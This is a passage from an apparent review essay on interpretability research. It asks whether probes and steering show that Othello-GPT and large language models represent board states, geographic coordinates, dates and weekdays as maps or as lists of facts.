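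$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

The linear probe for black and white scores 0.74, which is below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for mine and theirs scores 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. Garg found that adding the activations to the record of who played where improved a linear probe by 18 percentage points for mine and theirs, but not at all for black and white.

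A baseline has to leave out whatever makes the task hard. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* includes a version of Othello in which discs never flip and a disc's colour depends only on its square, as on a checkerboard. A colour probe could score perfectly on that game and show only that the network represents which squares are occupied. In ordinary Othello, flips make the board hard to work out, so Garg's baseline is demanding. Garg points out that a baseline that guessed flips by rules of thumb would score higher still, leaving less of the probe's accuracy to attribute to the network.

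### What would make it a map

Neither the floor nor the edits distinguish a map from a list of facts. A network could store sixty-four facts, one per square, and a list of the patterns that make each move legal, such as "D3 is legal if D3 is empty, D4 is theirs and D5 is mine". It would respond correctly to every edit, even on an impossible board, by checking each pattern against the stored facts. It would not need to represent D4 as lying between D3 and D5, and it would work just as well if arbitrary labels replaced the square names in both the facts and the patterns.

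If Othello-GPT held a map of the board, its representations of squares would be related to each other as the squares are. For example, the representation of D4 would be more similar to that of D5 than to that of H8, or squares on the same line would have similar representations. The model's later layers would also have to depend on these similarities.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such resemblances. An ordinary linear probe has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, and treats them all as unrelated. Lee and colleagues built a probe that has to separate square from colour, using the scheme that McCoy and colleagues applied to words and their roles in sentences. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$, each label $c$ has a vector $f_c$, and the probe scores every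 combination by

$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^\top B f_c.$$

The matrix $B$ is a linear function of the activation, so it changes from one position to the next, while the vectors for squares and labels stay fixed. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the probe got 99% of squares right. It has 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe, compressed to about the same size by a standard method, got only 85% right, so the smaller probe's accuracy comes from the particular structure of squares and colours. The model seems to represent the difference between "mine" and "theirs" in much the same way all over the board.

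On its own, this structure looks more like a set of propositions than a picture, because MINE(D5) also has one part for the square and another for its owner. The evidence for a map comes from the vectors for squares. Lee and colleagues never told the probe which squares are adjacent. For each square, they took the vectors closest to its own, choosing as many as the square has neighbours on the board. About 60% of these belonged to true neighbours, compared with about 10% expected by chance, and most of the others belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

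A probe can produce a pattern like this by itself. Li and colleagues had noticed years earlier that a plot of the probe's directions showed a jumbled version of the grid even when the network was untrained. Lee and colleagues therefore assigned a random vector to every combination of square and label, then made artificial activations by adding up the vectors for each of a set of real Othello positions. These activations contain no map, but a probe trained on them may still produce one, because the colours of nearby squares tend to be correlated in real games.

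To compare the two, they grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they are and measured how well this grouping predicts the similarity of their vectors. The $R^2$ was 0.54 for Othello-GPT and 0.24 for the artificial activations. For boards with randomly chosen colours it was 0.03, about what 63 group averages would explain by chance. So a substantial part of the apparent map comes from the positions and the probe, but a larger part seems to come from the network.

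The map also doesn't quite match distance on the board. Vectors are most similar for squares that are close together on a shared row, column or diagonal, where they can affect each other when a player traps discs. On a map of distance alone, D4 would resemble E6 more than D7, which is farther away. On a map of the lines of play, D4 might resemble D7 more, because the two squares are in line. Distance as such isn't useful to the network, so a map of the lines of play would be unsurprising.

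It is unknown whether later layers use the resemblances. Lee and colleagues' edits with their probe worked almost perfectly, even when they changed several squares at once. But such an edit replaces the colour at a square and keeps the square's vector, so it would work equally well if all 64 vectors were unrelated. A better test would be to put a disc at the average of the vectors for D4 and D6. If the later layers treated it somewhat like a disc on D5, they would be using the arrangement. If they treated it as two faint discs on D4 and D6, they would probably be using each square separately. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses separate representations of square and colour, only that its linear directions can be described that way.

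### Many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the network computes the board and the legal moves. Their best guess is that it combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, although they could not rule out a single compact procedure as well. Under one rule, in the first two layers, if a disc is played at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the move may have trapped discs in that column, but it can be wrong about B4 or C4, in which case later layers correct it.

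They also counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, such as the one for D3, and found 610 single units in the feed-forward networks that detect one pattern or a small group of patterns almost perfectly. Together, the units in layers 4 to 6 that concern a single move cover about three quarters of the patterns. But switching off one unit in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes similar results from *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which summarised each unit as a decision tree over features of the board. It found the units that check for trapped discs mainly in layers 5 and 6.

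Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty, and simpler clues, such as whether a square is surrounded by the player's own discs, may be enough to identify legal moves. Yet edits to the internal board still changed the predictions correctly in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network seems to use both the shortcuts and the board.

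The local rules in Othello-GPT don't rule out a real world model, though some people think they do. One reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If a computer made all the checks at once, an observer would have trouble seeing that they came from one short program. Another reader observed that a general rule for trapped discs might not save a transformer any work, since the transformer would need to apply the rule separately at every square within the same few layers. The rules for legal moves also need the state of the squares as input, and the edits show that this input comes from the represented board.

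The local rules are evidence against a map in which nearby squares have similar vectors. A unit that detects the pattern for D3 responds to three particular squares, much as a process might check the yes/no facts about a town on a road one at a time, and this works whether or not nearby squares have similar vectors. The weights do connect squares that lie on a line, so the board's lines exist in how the network processes its facts. That might count as a functional space in Kosslyn's sense, but a rather limited one, because nothing in it corresponds to graded distance.

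### The same board under other rules

Chawla and colleagues trained networks of the same design on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. In another, DelFlank, players may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear. Two games can therefore reach different boards after the same moves, or allow different next moves from the same board.

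A probe fitted to ordinary Othello could be used to edit the board in one of the other games, and the edits worked nearly as well as with that game's own probe. This helps with the doubt that, in ordinary Othello, the direction for "D5 is mine" might only make the moves B5, D3 and F5 more likely and C6 less likely, without representing the disc. In DelFlank, owning D5 makes the empty squares around it legal, so those same changes would give wrong answers. A direction that works under both rules is more likely to represent the disc itself. This is probably the best evidence that the network has a board state it can use under different rules.

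In a third experiment, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The probes' directions for the original and scrambled names were no more alike than chance would predict. After a single rotation of each layer's directions, the average similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions put through the same procedure. The model's board therefore does not depend on the names of the moves, but the match is not evidence of a map, because a rotation can also align two unrelated sets of directions if those within each set are at right angles.

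Many sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, so the network has to allow for both. Chawla and colleagues identified a few components in layers 4 and 5 that respond to squares where the two games would produce different discs. Adjusting these components shifted the network's predictions towards either game. Among moves legal in only one of the games, those legal in ordinary Othello initially received 48% of the probability. Adjusting the components in one direction raised this to 68%, and adjusting them in the other lowered it to 1%.

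The network seems to have worked out both boards already, rather than first choosing which rules to play by. In a related test, a push at layer 5 changed the moves but hardly affected how well a probe could read the NoMidFlip board. With DelFlank, by contrast, the network mostly kept only the ordinary board on sequences that are legal in both games, which are extremely rare after the first dozen moves. A push towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board from 67% to 77%, so a choice of rules early in the network can affect which board it computes.

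### Does it simulate play?

A simulator would compute the next board from the current board and a move. Nanda and colleagues found something in Othello-GPT that resembles part of this. A linear probe can detect which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting this signal for one disc changes the model's predicted moves, reducing the number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

But a transformer can't easily carry a fully computed board from one move to the next. Suppose the board is complete after layer 6. At the next move, only layers 7 and 8 can use it, and by then the network should already have computed the new board. A game can last 60 moves and there are only eight layers, so Othello-GPT has to reconstruct each position from the whole record of moves, using partial results from earlier positions. People who follow a game usually update the board they already have in mind. The local rules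 may be a reasonable substitute for updating the board.

The board edits leave the question open because Li and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, changed only the activation at the latest move. This tests whether the current board affects the predicted moves, but not whether an earlier board affects a later one. To test for a simulator, a researcher could change the board at move 10 and check whether the board at move 11 changes to match, or look in the activations for the board a move would produce before that move is played.

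Cao and colleagues studied the rules of play more directly, by examining activations after illegal moves. Linear probes could tell legal from illegal moves, which is partly to be expected because a network that predicts legal moves has to separate the two. The probes could also distinguish a disc on an occupied square from one that traps nothing or one played out of turn. Cao and colleagues also devised a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next and flags a turn if the steps from then on are unusually short compared with those before it. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranks the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time, or 75% when it works on features that a separate network extracts from the activations. Illegal moves therefore have a detectable effect on the activations, but Cao and colleagues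 did not test whether this effect changes what the network does next.

Vafa and colleagues tested a version of Othello-GPT trained on only about 140,000 championship games. Li and colleagues had found this version's board harder to read, and their probes misread at least 9% of squares. The model could treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have this problem, perhaps because random play produces so many unusual positions that the model could predict legal moves reliably only by tracking the board.

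## Coordinates of places and dates of events

The best-known decoded map comes from ordinary language models. It is also the finding most like Kosslyn's island, because it concerns distances between places. Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned only from moves, these models learn from text in which a city's name appears alongside its country, language and football clubs, so a decoder can use many cues to estimate the city's location.

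### A world map from Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected six datasets. Three contained the names of places, one set worldwide, one in the contiguous United States and one in New York City. The other three contained historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release date; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication date. Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name and headline through Llama-2, a family of openly released models from Meta, recorded the residual stream at the last token of the name or headline, and fitted a ridge regression probe at each layer.

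Besides $R^2$, the researchers report an error measure that accounts for how crowded a region is. A name's error is the share of all predictions that land closer to its true location or date than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 50%. The table's last column gives this error for names from a country, state, borough, century, decade or year that they left out of the probe's training. Both error columns are for the 70B model.

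| Names | Number | $R^2$, 7B model | $R^2$, 70B model | Error | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 10.5% | 12.2% |
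| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 18.2% | 20.0% |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer scored barely higher than linear ones. Asking for a place's coordinates before giving its name also made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve the information whether or not it is asked to. However, putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered the scores.

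Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn coherent representations of the world, not only superficial statistics. They called these representations "basic ingredients of a world model" but did not claim to have found a simulator.

### A map built from countries

Gurnee and Tegmark also described how a probe could draw this map without any help from the model's geometry. Suppose the activation contains a separate yes/no feature $m_c$ for each country $c$, and nothing else about location. A linear probe can then compute

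$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \bar{y}_c \, m_c$$

where $\bar{y}_c$ is the average latitude of the places in that country. It puts every French town in the middle of France. The model holds only facts such as IN(Lyon, France), and the researcher's labels supply the positions of the countries. This is Code C from the road example, with countries in place of kilometre marks.

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data tests for this, because a probe of this kind then has no useful weight for that country. The error more than doubled but stayed far below 50%. On a plot, the missing countries lay in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude.

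They admitted that yes/no features could still explain the result if some of those features apply across borders. A probe that has learned from Chile and Peru what "Spanish-speaking" and "Andean" imply about location could roughly locate Bolivia. Leaving out a century hardly mattered, but most missing centuries have neighbours on both sides, and people who died in 1795 have much in common with people who died in 1805.

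### How much the names give away

The spelling of a name can reveal a place's location. Gurnee and Tegmark's list includes entries like "Iowa's Dallas County", and a town whose name ends in "-shire" is probably in England. To measure this effect, Garg counted the runs of two to four characters in each name and trained decoders on the counts alone. The decoders reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. These scores are high, but the Llama-2 probes close between 63% and 77% of the gap between them and a perfect score, so much of the result remains after accounting for spelling.

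For New York City, the probes do not clearly beat the floor of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The 7B model's probe scores below the floor, and the 70B model's score of 0.36 lies inside the interval. Names of places in the city often contain a borough or a number, and a probe can do about as well from these as from the model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark had noticed that the largest model stood out most on this dataset, and suggested that still larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg's result removes the support for this suggestion, since a larger model may just make better use of the same clues. The probes also did little better than chance on boroughs left out of their training data.

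The results for dates are stronger after accounting for what spelling alone can predict. The 70B model's probes close 58% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score for historical figures, 54% for headlines, and about 86% for songs, films and books.

Barenholtz's averages of static embeddings capture some of what words mean, which spelling leaves out. Probes on these averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for probes on Llama-2-7B in the same study. To see what information a probe could use in the static vectors, Barenholtz looked for words that resemble the names of places farther east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and western ones to American universities such as "purdue". A probe can infer a good deal about a place's longitude from its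 similarity to these words together, although none of them specifies a longitude.

Averaged word vectors are the same for every place called Springfield. Barenholtz also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles. A simple algorithm learns each article's vector from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. These vectors reached 0.79 on both coordinates, level with Pythia-2.8B, and 0.80 on years of death, about the same as Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B did better on coordinates, reaching 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on the same places. Half of its predictions were within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

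The article vectors show that fixed associations, with no processing of context, can produce most of the score that first suggested a world model. They are not a strict lower bound, though, because the researcher picks the right article for each name, whereas a language model has to determine which Springfield is meant.

### Order within countries and centuries

As with the towns on the road, coarse knowledge can earn a high $R^2$ here. The variance of latitude has two parts,

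$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_c) + \overline{\mathrm{Var}(y \mid c)},$$

the variance of the country averages and the average variance within countries. By Barenholtz's calculation, the first part makes up 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude. For years of death, differences between centuries make up 99.6%. So a predictor that knew only each place's country, and always answered with that country's average, would score about 0.96. That is higher than any of the Llama-2 probes, and the predictor still could not say whether Lyon is north of Marseille.

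A map gives each place its own position, so the order of any two places follows from their positions even if nobody recorded that order. Knowing only that Lyon and Marseille are both in France isn't enough to work out which is farther north. Similarly, a timeline shows which of two people who died in the same century died first, but a list of the centuries in which people died doesn't.

To test for this finer order, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. The correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia-2.8B, and 0.06 and 0.05 with one set of static embeddings. Within centuries, no representation in this comparison exceeded 0.12. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country removes all order within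 countries, yet it raised the $R^2$ for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93.

One of Barenholtz's further analyses shows that the activations contain more local geography than the first probe found, and that much of it is not in the static embeddings. Ordering places correctly within countries does little to reduce an ordinary probe's error, since almost all of that error comes from getting countries wrong. Barenholtz therefore removed from the activations everything that country labels could linearly predict and fitted new probes to the remainder. Their overall $R^2$ was about zero, as expected, but for Llama-2-7B the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed everything that static embeddings could add. For years of death, the same procedure gave a correlation of only 0.13.

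A model with a real but imprecise map would also order places poorly within countries. France measures roughly 1,000 km from north to south, so a map with a typical error of 758 km would often put French towns in the wrong order. Very large countries would make a better test, because a map with that much error should still get the order of Canadian or Russian cities mostly right, while a list of countries would order them no better than Belgian cities.

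Barenholtz also left out whole continents, and every representation then did worse than guessing the average coordinates. For dates, a probe on Llama-2-7B could fill a gap in its training data but could not extend the timeline back past the earliest dates it was trained on. When it was trained without people who died between 1600 and 1814, its median error on them was 97 years, about the same as its overall error when trained on every period. When it was trained without people who died before 1151, its error on them was 509 years.

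### How word statistics make circles and curves

Barenholtz uses static embeddings to represent the view that models learn only word associations. But word associations may have the geometry of a map already. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. January and March are related much as June and August are, once one allows for how common each word is by itself. As a formula,

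$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, \tilde{C}(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, and $\tilde{C}$ is a function that depends only on distance. Sliding both months along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing, which physicists call translation symmetry.

Methods such as word2vec, which produce static embeddings, in effect look for vectors whose dot products match a normalised table of these co-occurrences. If the vectors have enough dimensions to match it exactly, then $w_i \cdot w_j = C(\Delta)$ for words a distance $\Delta$ apart, where $C$ is a rescaled version of $\tilde{C}$, and

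$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 = 2C(0) - 2C(\Delta).$$

As long as co-occurrence falls with distance in time or space, words for nearby times or places get nearby vectors, even though the algorithm is given no explicit information about time or place.

The symmetry also determines the shape. In a table of the twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted by one cell, and the main directions of variation in any such table are waves. The two slowest are $\cos(2\pi t/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi t/12)$ for month $t$, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so they give an open curve, with smaller ripples from the faster waves. Places vary in two directions and give a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues predicted the dominant waves for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between the states' centres. The main components of word embeddings,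 text embeddings and a large language model's activations all looked similar to the prediction.

This would explain why a weighted sum can read latitude from a bent sheet. Enough waves of different lengths can add up to nearly a straight line, which is what a probe needs. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of a probe on the $r$ strongest components can fall roughly as $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the representation is strongly curved.

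Their equations also suggest that such a map would distort long distances. For months and years, co-occurrence falls off roughly as $C(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. By the formula above, the vectors for two words differ by 1.12 if the words are $\sigma$ apart, 1.32 if they are $2\sigma$ apart, and 1.40 if they are $4\sigma$ apart. The difference can never exceed 1.41. Anything that relied on these distances could tell whether two dates were close together, but would have trouble telling how far apart two distant dates were.

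The geometry does not depend on any particular sentences. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences of one month with another from their table and computed the embeddings again. The months, excluding May because it is also a verb, still formed a circle in the right order. Other words also vary with the seasons. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". A handful of very seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

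### Tacit knowledge again?

This account resembles Pylyshyn's tacit knowledge explanation because it attributes the circle of months to what the models have learned rather than how they are built. Pylyshyn's code box is similar, since the pattern of its pulses doesn't come from how the box is built. Word2vec and a large language model are built very differently, but both develop the circle if they learn from text with the same statistics.

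But he used the explanation to show that people's scanning times do not require a spatial format, since the knowledge behind them could be in any format. In Karkada and colleagues' account, the knowledge takes the form of distances between vectors. Their account therefore explains how an analog format might arise and is not an alternative to one.

The origin of a geometry does not generally determine its format. A surveyor can draw a map from a table of measurements or copy coordinates from a map into a list. But the origin does affect what we can infer. If any system that compresses word co-occurrences develops these curves, finding one in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it.

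Where the map comes from also affects what it represents. London is about three times as far from New York as from Minsk, but writers probably mention London and New York together far more often. If co-occurrence alone shapes the activations, London should lie closer to New York than to Minsk in them. Comparisons like this would separate the structure of the text from the structure of the world, which Williams proposed to do by intervention. They would also show whether a language model's many layers correct the map that word statistics provide.

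### A sphere of stars and the edge of the map

Most of this work fits positions and does not test distances directly. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested distances in the night sky. They gave seven open models 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", filled in with 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They reduced the activations to their main components and predicted each object's position with a probe fitted to all the others. For six of the models, the highest $R^2$ at any layer was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median error was between 12° and 21°, which is about the radius of a constellation or somewhat more.

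Star catalogues list positions by right ascension and declination, the sky's versions of longitude and latitude. On a flat chart of these numbers, a star at 359° of right ascension and one at 1° lie at opposite edges, although they are neighbours in the sky. To find out which arrangement the activations follow, Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted the squared distance between the activations $v_i$ and $v_j$ for two objects as

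$$\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2 \approx \sum_k \beta_k (c_{k,i} - c_{k,j})^2$$

where the $c_k$ include both the three coordinates of a point on a sphere and the two numbers on the chart. In the eight strongest components, right ascension got a weight of zero or less, while the sphere's coordinates got substantial weights. This is good evidence for a sphere, and better evidence about distance than any $R^2$ for position.

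It is weaker evidence that the model consults a map. The sphere almost vanished from the strongest components when the prompts were about something else, such as who first observed an object. With the original prompts, the model is about to name a neighbour of X, and objects with the same neighbours have the same answers. A list of which objects are neighbours might therefore be enough to produce activations arranged like a sphere, just as a table of distances is enough to reconstruct a map.

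The models can also locate objects in the sky much more accurately than the sphere suggests. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates outright, models that reason before answering placed most stars and other objects to within 1°. One of these was gpt-oss-120b, the only model without a clear sphere, so a model can evidently give precise positions without the sphere that the probes looked for. This model may store the coordinates as facts, or represent the sky in a way that these prompts don't bring out.

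The edge of a flat world map usually runs through the Pacific. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this edge in text embeddings, single vectors that a model outputs for a whole text. Without fitting a probe, they subtracted the vectors of a few places at one end of a range from those of places at the other end, and ranked the remaining places along the resulting line. The ranking agreed well with the true order for cities from Tokyo eastwards to Manhattan (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The value was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest and only 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo.

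The high score across the Pacific suggests that longitude wraps around, because on a flat map with its edge in the Pacific, someone coming from Tokyo would reach Manhattan before Los Angeles. Feuerstein and colleagues present this only as a hint. California also has closer ties to Asia than New York does, and text about those ties could produce the same order. The sky study's test of squared distances would be easy to repeat with cities.

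### Years that crowd together

Feuerstein and colleagues also ranked daily news from 2020 to 2025 along a line from early to late. The line worked well for dates between its two ends and badly outside them. They conclude that it reflects how topics change over a particular period and is not a universal axis of time. They may be right, but a curved timeline would give the same result, because a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve points in the wrong direction farther along. Karkada and colleagues expect the representation of historical time to be curved. Curvature could also explain Barenholtz's missing continents, so failures to extrapolate count against a straight timeline or a flat map more than against a curved one.

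Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked models about the distances between years. They had twelve models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, rate how similar two years are from 0 to 1, for every pair from 1525 to 2524. The larger models spread out the years around the present and crowded together those far from it. In most models, the best predictor of the ratings for two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of 2025 was

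$$d(i,j) = \big|\log|2025 - i| - \log|2025 - j|\big|.$$

For years on opposite sides of the reference year, the measure adds the two logarithms. It puts 2005 and 2015 nearly 29 times as far apart as 1605 and 1615. When the prompt described the same figures as numbers instead of years, most models' ratings fitted an ordinary logarithm better, so the digits alone don't explain why the ratings for years depend on distance from the present.

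People judge many magnitudes, from brightness to number, on a roughly logarithmic scale, a pattern psychologists call the Weber–Fechner law. Li and colleagues found traces of it inside the models as well. In the larger models, a group of units that respond more strongly to years than to other numbers was least active for years near the present, and its activity rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from the present. In one layer of Qwen2.5-72B, this curve explained 76% of the variance for past years.

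A compressed timeline can still be analog, just as Mercator's projection is still a map even though it enlarges Greenland. But a list of facts could produce the same ratings, because writers have recorded many separate events for 2005 and 2015, while most readers know nearly the same things about 1605 as about 1615. The models also rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because text contains few distinct events for the future, and future years were already close together in three separate text-embedding models. An explanation based on shared facts predicts this difference, while a logarithmic timeline centred on the present would need a further assumption to explain it.

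### Do the models use these coordinates?

Most of the evidence that models use these representations concerns time. Gurnee and Tegmark found single units whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One of them, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed this unit at a range of values and gave the model prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. The unit can therefore affect a predicted date, but three works are a small sample and a decade is a coarse measure.

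Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, provides a larger test. An ordinary probe predicts the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe searches for any smooth function $f$ of the year that a weighted sum of the activation can predict, by making

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot h_i - b\big)^2$$

small for works with release dates $z_i$ and activations $h_i$, with penalties for large weights and for very wiggly functions. It then looks for a second function unrelated to the first, and so on. Finally, it estimates the direction in which each function moves the activations, which together trace out a curve with one point $\hat{\phi}(z)$ for every date.

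In Llama-2-7B, the first function for time was almost exactly the year. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, five of them roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. For US places, many of the 32 functions picked out single states. This pattern would be expected if the model had a yes/no feature for each state, but it also fits Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that models use a mesh of reference points at several scales. A town between two reference points would then be represented as a mixture of both, and whether the mixture worked as a position would depend on how later layers use the proportions.

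Modell then tried to change the release years the model gave. At the last token of a work's title, he added $100\,\hat{\phi}(z)$ to the activation $h$, for each target year $z$ from 1950 to 2019, and recorded the model's answer. He did this for 1,400 works at every layer. The answers tended to move towards the target year, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, and the effect was gone by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model still gave years about as reliably as before.

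So the model does use something along this curve when it outputs a date. Modell's steering curve covered seventy target years in only three dimensions, so the points for neighbouring years must be close together, and later layers must respond to fairly small differences in position. That fits a magnitude better than seventy unrelated symbols. But a set of units that each respond to a few years could do the same, and every point on the curve stood for a year that occurs in the training data. Averaging the points for 1970 and 1990 would be a more informative test. If later layers treat the average as a position, the model should tend to answer 1980, whereas answers split between 1970 and 1990 would suggest that they treated it as two separate dates.

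There is much less evidence for places. Modell ran no steering test on them, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave the role of their sphere open. Karkada and colleagues write that models exploit the geometry of their representations, but their examples are analogies, arithmetic and line breaks, not geography. Williams describes an experiment in which moving a city's activation away from its true coordinates made models worse at naming its country. This shows that location matters for a fact about countries, but not that a model calculates the distance between two cities from the distance between their activations. To test that, a researcher could shift Lyon's activation in small steps towards Berlin's and ask after each step whether Lyon is closer to Warsaw or to Madrid. If the model uses a map, its answer should change at a point that the researcher can calculate from the positions of the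 four cities. If it looks up the country first, its answer should change when it no longer treats Lyon as French.

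## The circle of weekdays

The days of the week are a good test of whether in-between values represent anything in a language model. There are only seven days, each is a single token in the most closely studied models, and their activations form one of the clearest shapes found so far. In the right two dimensions, the activations lie on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The circle probably comes from word statistics, as the circle of months seems to. Researchers disagree about whether points on the circle between the days represent anything.

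### Finding the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circle without looking specifically for weekdays. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn many directions and rebuild each activation as a sum of only a few of them. They grouped similar directions, then looked at the activations rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2, the activations from one group formed a ring of the days of the week, and those from other groups formed rings of the months and of the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had rings for days and months.

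If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, an ideal ring puts day $d$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

Neighbouring days are then 51.4° apart. The straight-line distance between two days is 0.87 times the radius if they are one day apart, 1.56 times if they are two days apart, and 1.95 times if they are three days apart. If the days were seven unrelated symbols, like the eleven separate facts of Code C, every pair would be equally far apart.

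Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the ring by giving them 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about as many as expected from guessing, although it has the ring too.

They then changed the model's activation at the name of the day. They fitted a probe that reads the ring's two coordinates, wrote in the coordinates of a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the ring, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the model uses the ring to identify the day the problem starts from.

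### Adding days without going round the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B solves problems like "two days from Monday" by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum. For "six months after August", it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then turns 14 into February. It doesn't count steps round a ring, which would be closer to how people seem to turn a mental image.

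They showed this by copying part of an activation from one problem to another. When they copied it from a months problem into an unrelated addition, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. That figure includes some answers that were off by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Copying from 6 + 8 into a months problem tended to produce February. A set of 28 units performs most of the addition in layer 18, and the model uses mostly the same units for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

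These units track the sum on several circles at once, but the circle of days is not among them. Their circles repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among other periods, which suits decimal arithmetic. At the last token of the problem, where the model does the adding, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably detect the circle of days until layers 22 to 25, by which time the sum was complete.

The two findings are compatible, because changing the starting day on the ring would change which number goes into the sum, and so the answer. In that case, the model uses the ring to identify a day, which seven unrelated symbols could do equally well. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model closely, so other models may work differently.

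### A curve through seven averages

The best case for a continuous ring comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token, just before the answer, at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

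They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. These lists form a ring as well, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the remainder on its neighbours. The distance between two lists $p$ and $q$ is

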